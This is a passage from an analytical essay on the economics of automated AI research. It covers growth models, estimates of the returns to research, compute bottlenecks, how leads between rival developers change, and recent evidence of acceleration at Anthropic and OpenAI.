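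When each actor automates also matters. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. A thousandfold increase in L multiplies the growth rate by about 63 if λ is 0.6 and by 8 if λ is 0.3. This one-time jump does not require r to exceed 1. If two rivals are both growing at 75% a year and one automates three months before the other, an eightfold jump in its growth rate would multiply the ratio between them by about 3.7 in those three months, assuming the new rate holds steady. The jump would be smaller if a shortage of compute for experiments held research back. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu reach opposite answers on whether it would from two versions of their model in *Will Compute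 Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Critics disagree about whether treating research labour as compute times efficiency understates or overstates what AI could do. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because the equation describes a growing number of copies of a researcher whose ability stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the equation lets numbers make up for any lack of ability. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's objection seems more damaging to forecasts of the next few years, when AI may be able to do some research tasks very cheaply and others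 not at all.

### More compute against better software

Under full automation, an actor's growth rate is

g = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

Doubling compute multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while doubling software efficiency multiplies it by only 2^(λ−β). Either change doubles the number of automated researchers, but an actor with better software has fewer easy improvements left. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling compute raises the growth rate by 52%, and doubling efficiency raises it by 15%.

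A follower with more compute can therefore overtake a leader with better software, even when growth is superexponential. Suppose the leader has twice the follower's efficiency and the follower has twice the leader's compute, so they begin with equal numbers of automated researchers. If the leader's efficiency starts growing at 50% a year, continuously compounded, the follower's starts at 66%, and the two develop as follows.

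| Years from start | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Follower's automated researchers per leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 2.9 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| 4 | 26 | 43 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 195 | 2,550 | 26 |

The follower catches up in efficiency after about 2.9 years, and the acceleration that had favoured the original leader then favours the follower. Until that point, a comparison of software alone would show the original leader ahead. However, the two actors start with equal research capacity, and the follower has more at all times after the start.

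The previous section showed that a follower overtakes if its productivity exceeds the leader's by more than a factor of R₀^ε, where R₀ is the initial lead ratio. Here productivity is proportional to C^λ, so the follower's compute must exceed the leader's by more than a factor of

R₀^(1 − 1/r)

This threshold depends only on the size of the lead and on r. With r at 1.5, a follower can overcome a twofold efficiency lead with 26% more compute than the leader, and a tenfold lead with 2.2 times as much. With r at 1.2, it needs 12% more compute for the twofold lead and 47% more for the tenfold one. With r at 3, it needs 59% more and 4.6 times as much, respectively. A follower only just above the threshold would overtake very late, perhaps after the growth law had stopped applying, so in practice it would need a larger margin.

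A software lead therefore gives little protection unless r is large, and the actor with more compute is more likely to win a long contest. This result assumes that both actors use all their compute for research and that neither can get more.

### When people still do some of the work

AI companies are somewhere between these cases. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The remaining work could limit the overall pace of research and development, however good AI becomes at the work it does.

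Tadepalli models research as a large collection of tasks. AI can do some of them, only humans can do the others, and the amounts of human labour and compute are fixed. The tasks are complements, meaning extra work on one is a poor replacement for missing work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one can replace the other. The model assumes σ is below 1, and at σ = 0 extra work on one task cannot make up for any missing work on another.

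Technological progress then has two effects. It raises efficiency, meaning the amount of work that a unit of compute does on the tasks that AI can perform. It also raises what Tadepalli calls capability, the share of tasks that AI can perform at all. Efficiency rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these conditions:

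- Efficiency must improve fast enough: λη > β.
- The human-only share must shrink fast enough: λμ > (1−σ)β.

The table shows why progress on one cannot replace progress on the other. It gives the total research capacity, measured in human researchers, of a company that has 1,000 human researchers and assigns people and compute to tasks optimally, with σ set at 0.5.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Capacity if compute does the work of 4,000 researchers | Capacity if compute does the work of 40,000 researchers |
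|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,200 | 3,900 |
| 80% | 5,000 | 17,900 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 39,900 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 41,000 |

In the top row, making AI ten times as efficient adds only 22% to research capacity, because people must still do half the tasks. Even unlimited efficiency would raise capacity only to 4,000. In general, the ceiling on capacity is the number of human researchers divided by (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. If people must do 10% of the tasks, they can concentrate on those, and the ceiling is ten times the number of human researchers at σ = 0 and a hundred times at σ = 0.5.

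In the left-hand column, capacity stops rising once AI can do 80% of the tasks. The company has 5,000 researchers' worth of labour in total, and extending AI to more tasks only spreads the same compute more thinly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers.

The proof follows the same reasoning. As technology advances, research capacity grows in proportion to A^m, where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). Putting this into Jones's equation gives a long-run exponent of

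ε = λm − β

If AI can do every task and η is 1, this reduces to λ − β, the result for full automation. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, η = 1 and σ = 0.5, growth accelerates only if μ is above 1/3, which means each doubling of the technology must remove at least 21% of the remaining human-only share. If μ is only 0.2, ε is −0.16 and growth eventually slows, even though a forecast based only on r, which is 1.5, would predict acceleration.

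In this model, AI never does all of the research, but acceleration can continue without limit if the human share shrinks quickly enough. It is unclear whether real progress is that fast. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The model omits the compute that experiments use. It also treats better-than-human judgement about what to research only as greater efficiency on that task, which leaves out one way others expect an explosion to happen. Tadepalli's objection to the simpler model also applies here, though with less force, because enough lower-quality work can still substitute for excellent work within each task.

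For two rivals, the slower kind of progress also determines which resource matters. If efficiency improves more slowly, research capacity eventually depends on compute, and the results on compute and software above hold with small changes. If the human-only share shrinks more slowly, capacity eventually depends on the number of human researchers, and extra compute makes almost no difference. Either the company with the best staff or the one with the most hardware could therefore win, depending on which tasks are hard to automate.

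### Feedback through other industries and the wider economy

Better AI can speed up research by several routes at once. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw these routes as loops in a diagram. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops from the level of technology to new improvements sum to more than 1. Under full automation, the direct loop contributes 1−β and the loop through automated researchers contributes λ, so the total is 1+λ−β, as before.

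The elasticities can change, so growth may accelerate for a while and then slow when some input runs short. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the combined loops were below the threshold as of September 2026 but getting stronger. They add that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI's capabilities do not, for example if capabilities approached a hard ceiling. A widening lead in efficiency would then be weak evidence of a widening lead in capabilities.

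Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend Jones's model to include two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one industry makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes superexponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single industry could do so alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to theoretically infinite growth within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not change the result as long as automation advanced fast enough.

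A simplified case with two industries shows how 5% can matter. Suppose that AI labour depends on both software efficiency and chip performance, that AI does all software research, and that a 1% increase in AI labour raises the research input for chips by f percent. Leaving out the economic loop, growth accelerates if

r(software) + f × r(chips) > 1

Moore's law implies an r of about 5 for chips, because β was about 0.2 with λ at 1. If r for software is 0.9, software alone falls short of the threshold, but adding 5% of the r for chips, or 0.25, brings the total to 1.15, which is enough. In the formula, even a weak link to an industry with high returns raises the total substantially, though feedback through chips would be slower than feedback through software because new chips take time to design and manufacture.

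Acceleration of this kind need not widen the lead between two AI companies. Suppose that both buy the same improving chips in equal amounts, and that r for software is 0.9 and λ is 0.6. Better chips speed up both companies' research by the same factor, so their growth rates differ only because of their software. Since ε for software is slightly negative, the company with better software grows a little more slowly. Both grow superexponentially, but a twofold lead would shrink to about 1.55 by the time the follower's software had improved a thousandfold. The follower reaches each level of software with better chips than the leader had at that level, so it does not retrace the leader's path. Superexponential growth can widen a lead only if the loop that drives it runs through something the leader does not share with its rivals.

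## Estimating returns to AI research from data

Fully automated AI research would accelerate only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. No developer has yet automated all of its research, so researchers have to estimate r from years when people did most of the work. They usually compare how fast AI software improved in those years with how fast research effort grew.

As the previous section showed, if research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. If g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R that of research input, then

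r = g_A / g_R

Both growth rates have to be logarithmic, so that r compares doublings of efficiency with doublings of research input. Suppose efficiency triples every year while research input doubles. Then r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Dividing the percentage increases, 200% by 100%, would wrongly give 2. If efficiency only doubles each year, r is 1.0.

An error in either growth rate causes an error in r. If research input doubles each year and efficiency grows between 1.5-fold and fourfold, r could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2. Published estimates differ mostly because they are based on different definitions of efficiency and research.

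### Estimates from published papers

Recent work starts from *Estimating idea production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. For computer vision, they measured research input by the number of different authors who had published on both vision and deep learning, the neural-network approach behind modern AI. Over the decade to 2022, the computing needed to recognize images with a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Their median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4.

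They applied similar methods to other kinds of software, with very different results. Eth and Davidson list central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems. The reinforcement learning figure concerns how much data a system needs, which is related to computing efficiency but distinct from it.

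Chess has the best data of these fields, because engine ratings record progress continuously, while most fields have only an average rate. It also has the lowest estimate, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12 that Tadepalli derives from the reported standard error. However, the chess programs in the study did not use deep learning, which makes chess one of the less relevant cases.

Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software was higher, at roughly 1 to 4, partly because of a comparison with algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which they took to imply an r of about 4 (3.6 using logarithmic rates). They advised great caution with this figure, and the number of programmers is a poor guide to the number of people inventing algorithms.

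Their other reason was that the vision estimate leaves out much of AI progress. They thought that gains made after the main training run, for example through fine-tuning or better tools, might double r, and that new capabilities might double it again. The first adjustment rests on an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that such gains were worth as much as a threefold yearly increase in training compute. But this adjustment assumes that research effort on these techniques grew no faster than effort on training algorithms, which seems doubtful for techniques that few people worked on before large language models existed.

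In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), also for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill updated the estimates. They counted papers and added estimates for language models, the kind of AI that matters most here. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden had made another estimate for computer vision earlier that year.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
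| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |

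The language-model estimate is the best evidence that r is above 1, since its entire 90% interval lies above that threshold. It is also the source of the 1.9 in the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite.

How fast progress would accelerate also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's fitted values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an exponent of 0.39. They calculated that if efficiency initially doubled every 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill regard exponents above 1 as unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ or β alone. With the same r and λ = 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

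### Estimates from company data

Paper counts are a poor measure of the large engineering teams that train modern AI systems. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second approach, using data on OpenAI's staff and compute after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimated that staff grew 2.3-fold a year (0.85 in logarithmic terms) and compute grew 3.7-fold (1.3). Training efficiency grew about threefold a year (1.1).

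To combine staff and compute into one research input, they weighted each by its share of research spending, on the reasoning that a company spends most on what contributes most. With compute at about two thirds of spending, research input grew at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

This gives an r of 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. If staff were the only research input, the same data would give 1.29. Counting experiments as an input therefore moves the estimate from above the threshold to below it.

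The choice matters even more for automated research on a fixed amount of hardware, where AI can multiply the labour but not the compute for experiments. In Ho and Whitfill's baseline formula, labour has an exponent of only one third, so doubling it raises research input by 26%. They conclude that in this case all their estimates of r should be divided by three, which puts them all below 1. The company-based estimate would fall to about 0.32. These reductions assume that labour can replace experiments only as much as the formula allows, which nobody has established.

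Tadepalli also used company headcounts but measured efficiency differently. The number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how cheaply it can run a model, but earlier estimates mostly measured how cheaply it can train one. Because data on running costs are limited, Tadepalli gave them half the total weight and split the other half equally among three training-based measures. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of 0.86), each measure on its own would imply the following.

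| Measure of efficiency | Yearly gain | Weight | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the scale of training | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

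The weighted average of the returns is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This interval probably understates the uncertainty, because Tadepalli based its width only on the margins of error reported for the individual measures and did not account for the disagreement between them. The last measure falls far outside the interval.

The result is just as sensitive to which researchers are included. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grew at only about 23% a year, much slower than at the leading companies. Using that rate would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4. The right rate to use depends on how much of the leading companies' progress comes from ideas developed elsewhere.

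### Adding the spread of AI to new tasks

Tadepalli's second condition for acceleration is that the share of research tasks only humans can do shrinks fast enough. No public list of research tasks records this share over time, so Tadepalli inferred it from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system succeeds at 50% of the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

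Tadepalli attributed 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. Tadepalli then used the human completion times for METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work lies beyond any given task length. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability returns, which also have to exceed 1, were 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

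The 60% behind this seemingly high figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and no person's measured time exceeded 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than an hour would lower the estimated capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much research.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its range of plausible values. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. In another 37%, AI spread to new tasks quickly enough but efficiency did not improve fast enough.

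Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it reflects ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress is the most important input. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

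### How much does a better model speed up research?

Cunningham and colleagues took a different approach to the threshold, asking how much each improvement in AI must raise research productivity for the improvements to sustain their own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7.

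In Epoch AI's data, raising the index by one point takes about 15% more effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If hardware is fixed, the whole increase must come from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research input had both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1, so a 15% gain in efficiency requires about 15% more research input. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

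They compared the threshold with the actual effect over the 16 points gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

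Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Research also needs compute, so making staff four times as fast at their tasks does not make research four times as productive. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been growing, because a model that can carry out whole projects adds more than one that only completes lines of code.

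The 15% threshold also depends on r, so whether current AI appears to fall short depends partly on which estimate of r one accepts. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, 1.89, the threshold would be about 8%, and the 9% figure would already exceed it. With Tadepalli's estimate, 1.07, the threshold would be about 14%, and the 9% figure would fall short.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

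Some errors arise because researchers use ideas from other fields. Modern language models use residual connections, a technique for training very deep networks that owes much to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the researchers who developed it. Data from a single company also leave out academic research. According to Ho and Whitfill, academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the growth of research input and raise r. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out a field causes no error if its workforce grows at the same rate as those already counted.

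Efficiency is no easier to measure. Published estimates for AI software range from a threefold gain each year for training language models to a tenfold gain for all software improvements together. If research input triples each year, these estimates imply r values of 1.0 and 2.1. Most studies give only an average rate over several years, so analysts have to assume steady progress. If progress sped up after the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth no longer equals r.

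Progress that depends on scale is a more serious problem. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI models with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They found that only a factor of about 2.6 of the nearly 7,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, saves a great deal of computing in a large training run but relatively little in a small one. Much of the apparent improvement in software may therefore have depended on more hardware, in which case r would be lower on fixed hardware than in estimates from historical data.

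Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than for others. Researchers with fixed hardware might find different improvements. This is plausible, but nobody has done that research, so its rate of progress can only be guessed, not measured.

All these estimates describe the returns to human research, and AI researchers may run out of good ideas sooner. In July 2026, METR compared agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results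 came from a single run on one task. If the pattern is general, a million AI researchers would add far less than a million people, even if each could match a person on a short project.

AI may also have advantages. In an April 2026 comparison by Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. An estimate based on numbers of researchers would miss much of the benefit of better judgement. This error would make the estimates of r too low, while scale dependence would make them too high, so there is no simple correction.

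The largest extrapolation is in the size of the workforce. Economists developed Jones's equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour many times within months. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers would have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

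### Evidence that progress is already speeding up

AI is doing a growing share of the work in AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure the use of AI, but not how much it sped up research.

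The most detailed attempt to measure that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

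METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

However, the size of the acceleration depends on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable methods gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less specialised for benchmarks than others. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed from the published report, saying it could help competitors.

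Anthropic's own estimates were similar. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private risk report put the speed-up of its research at slightly below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

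*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation for the timing. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced large-scale training for reasoning. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have been gaining from the same advance a year later. Public scores are sparse, and this explanation does not address METR's unpublished evidence. But it would help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when all developers are included, and it shows that one company's trend can be a misleading guide to the whole field.

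OpenAI's data show a much sharper change. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

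OpenAI's research may not have become seven times as productive, because loss also falls when a company trains larger models. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the accumulated improvements together and caught up on compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that came out around the time of the break as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to OpenAI's rate of progress than the slow progress before the break or the fast progress after it.

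Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other measures of OpenAI's progress do not show the same break. METR suggests this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, which pretraining loss does not capture. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that this loss also leaves out everything a model learns in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a 22-point gain would otherwise take about 30 times as much effective compute.

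METR's assessment is the better evidence of acceleration because METR used several kinds of data and tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Based on that assessment, a moderate speed-up at Anthropic is likely. OpenAI's record could reflect a large speed-up or recovery from a delay.

### Faster progress does not show that r is above 1

Even a confirmed acceleration would not establish the value of r, because progress also speeds up at any r when research effort grows faster. With r at 0.8, raising the yearly growth of research effort from twofold to fourfold would eventually double the growth rate of efficiency. AI tools that take over more tasks, growing budgets and new hardware can all accelerate progress in this way without a self-sustaining loop.

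Between any two dates, Jones's equation relates the change in the growth rate, g, to the changes in research effort, R, and efficiency, A:

ln(g₂/g₁) = λ × ln(R₂/R₁) − β × ln(A₂/A₁)

Suppose efficiency rises fivefold over some period and is growing twice as fast at the end as at the beginning. If λ is 0.6, r depends on how much research effort rose over that period.

| Growth in research effort | Implied β | Implied r |
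|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.09 | 7.0 |
| 10-fold | 0.43 | 1.4 |
| 30-fold | 0.84 | 0.7 |

The same doubling in speed can therefore go with returns far above 1 or well below it. A larger rise in research effort implies lower returns, because the same acceleration took more research to produce. Once AI does much of the work, headcounts no longer measure that rise, and outsiders don't know how much human labour the AI's work is equivalent to.

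Progress can also be very fast at first, even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.9 and efficiency initially doubles in three days once AI research is fully automated. The first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, and someone watching only the first few months would probably call it an explosion. Diminishing returns would then slow progress to about a year and a half's worth in the second year and about one year's worth in the third.

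The pattern after a speed-up is more informative than the speed-up itself. If r is above 1 and AI does nearly all the research, the growth rate should keep rising even when hardware and human staff stay the same. A one-time gain would more typically produce a single step up to a faster but steady rate, which is how nostalgebraist describes the trends at both companies. Compute, staff and the use of AI are growing together, so the data cannot show what would happen if only the AI improved.

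To get better measurements, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Those shares could be used to estimate the growth of total research effort. The group also suggests randomly assigning labour and compute to research teams. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

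## How long acceleration could last: compute, cycle times and ceilings

A small lead becomes a large one only after much more growth, especially when acceleration is mild, so how far a lead can widen depends on how long acceleration lasts. Acceleration could end because research runs short of compute for experiments, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time, or because the technology reaches a ceiling. A compute shortage favours whoever has more compute. A minimum cycle time tends to hold the ratio between leader and follower steady, and a shared ceiling eventually brings that ratio back to 1.

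### Whether labour can replace experiments

AI research needs labour to think up and interpret experiments, and compute to run them. On fixed hardware, automation multiplies only the labour. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between labour and compute rather than between different research tasks. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. They would be good substitutes if careful planning could replace most experiments, and strong complements if nobody could judge an idea without a large training run.

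The usual formula for combining research labour, L, and experiments, E, into total research input, F, is

F = [γE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on experiments. When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term fades away as labour becomes abundant and F approaches a limit that depends only on E. The table shows how much research input rises when γ is 0.5, both inputs start at 1 and only labour increases.

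| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of σ for other parts of the economy imply that AI research could run at most between about 2 and 100 times as fast as today. For American manufacturing σ is about 0.7, which would limit AI research to about six times today's speed, however many AI researchers a company had.

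In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu worked out when fully automated research on fixed hardware would keep accelerating. In terms of the duplication parameter λ, the idea-difficulty parameter β and the returns to research r, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, so r must be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1−γ)λ must exceed β, so r must be above 1/(1−γ).
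- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that improvements would have to get easier to find as technology advances.

When σ = 1, the condition is r > 3 if γ is two thirds, the weight Ho and Whitfill gave compute. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

These conditions describe the very long run. Growth can accelerate for a while even when σ is below 1, but the acceleration can end long before research input gets near its limit. Let s be the percentage rise in research input from 1% more labour. The acceleration exponent at any moment is ε = λs − β, so growth accelerates only while s is above 1/r. With equal weights, s starts at one half, so r must be above 2 for growth to accelerate at all. If r is 3 and σ is 0.83, acceleration ends once labour has grown 32-fold relative to experiments.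 A company whose research labour grew a thousandfold through automation would pass that point immediately. With λ at 0.6, its progress would become about four times as fast and then slow down.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. Compute's share of research spending should therefore have fallen if labour and compute are complements, because companies would still have needed people to go with the compute, and risen if they are substitutes, because companies would have shifted heavily towards compute. Compute per employee grew fast enough to imply a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes the two strong substitutes.

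Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error, and at zero extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

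The low estimate depends heavily on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute was always one third of training compute. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they based this ratio on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant from year to year. If companies in fact ran fewer as the price rose, the estimate of σ would be too low. The high estimate is also fragile, since another way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold, although with equal weights the limit on research input would still be about 300 times the starting level. Overall, the data are compatible with almost any view of how serious the bottleneck is.

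Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than in manufacturing. Industries replace one input with another more easily when they have years to reorganise, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days. The economic estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they cover the effect of adding workers but not of having better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best would make progress six times as fast as one staffed by median employees. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. It estimates a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

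Even with σ in that range, acceleration would end early if the number of useful experiments were fixed, as the calculation above shows. Forethought's most important argument is therefore that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same hardware can train twice as many models of a given ability. Experiments, labour and therefore research input then all rise in proportion to A, and ε is λ − β whatever the value of σ. But if useful experiments must stay close to the size of the largest models, greater efficiency makes each experiment more capable without reducing the compute it needs, and the bottleneck remains.

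History gives some support to Forethought's side. Over the decade before 2025, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, because more researchers could not have made up for fewer large experiments if σ were that low. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the research workforce also grew quickly in those years.

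### When the lead follows compute

If experiments do become the bottleneck, research input approaches a fixed multiple of E, and software no longer affects how much research an actor can do. With constant hardware, Jones's equation then makes A^β rise by a fixed amount each year, in proportion to E^λ. The ratio between two actors' levels of technology tends to

A₁/A₂ → (E₁/E₂)^r

This matches the earlier result for human researchers, with compute for experiments in place of staff, so a lead in software again disappears if both sides have the same compute. With β at 0.4, a twofold lead falls to 1.35 once the follower has improved tenfold and to 1.13 once it has improved a hundredfold. The leader also reaches the bottleneck first, because its better software gives it more labour per experiment. The outcome would then depend largely on how much compute each side owns.

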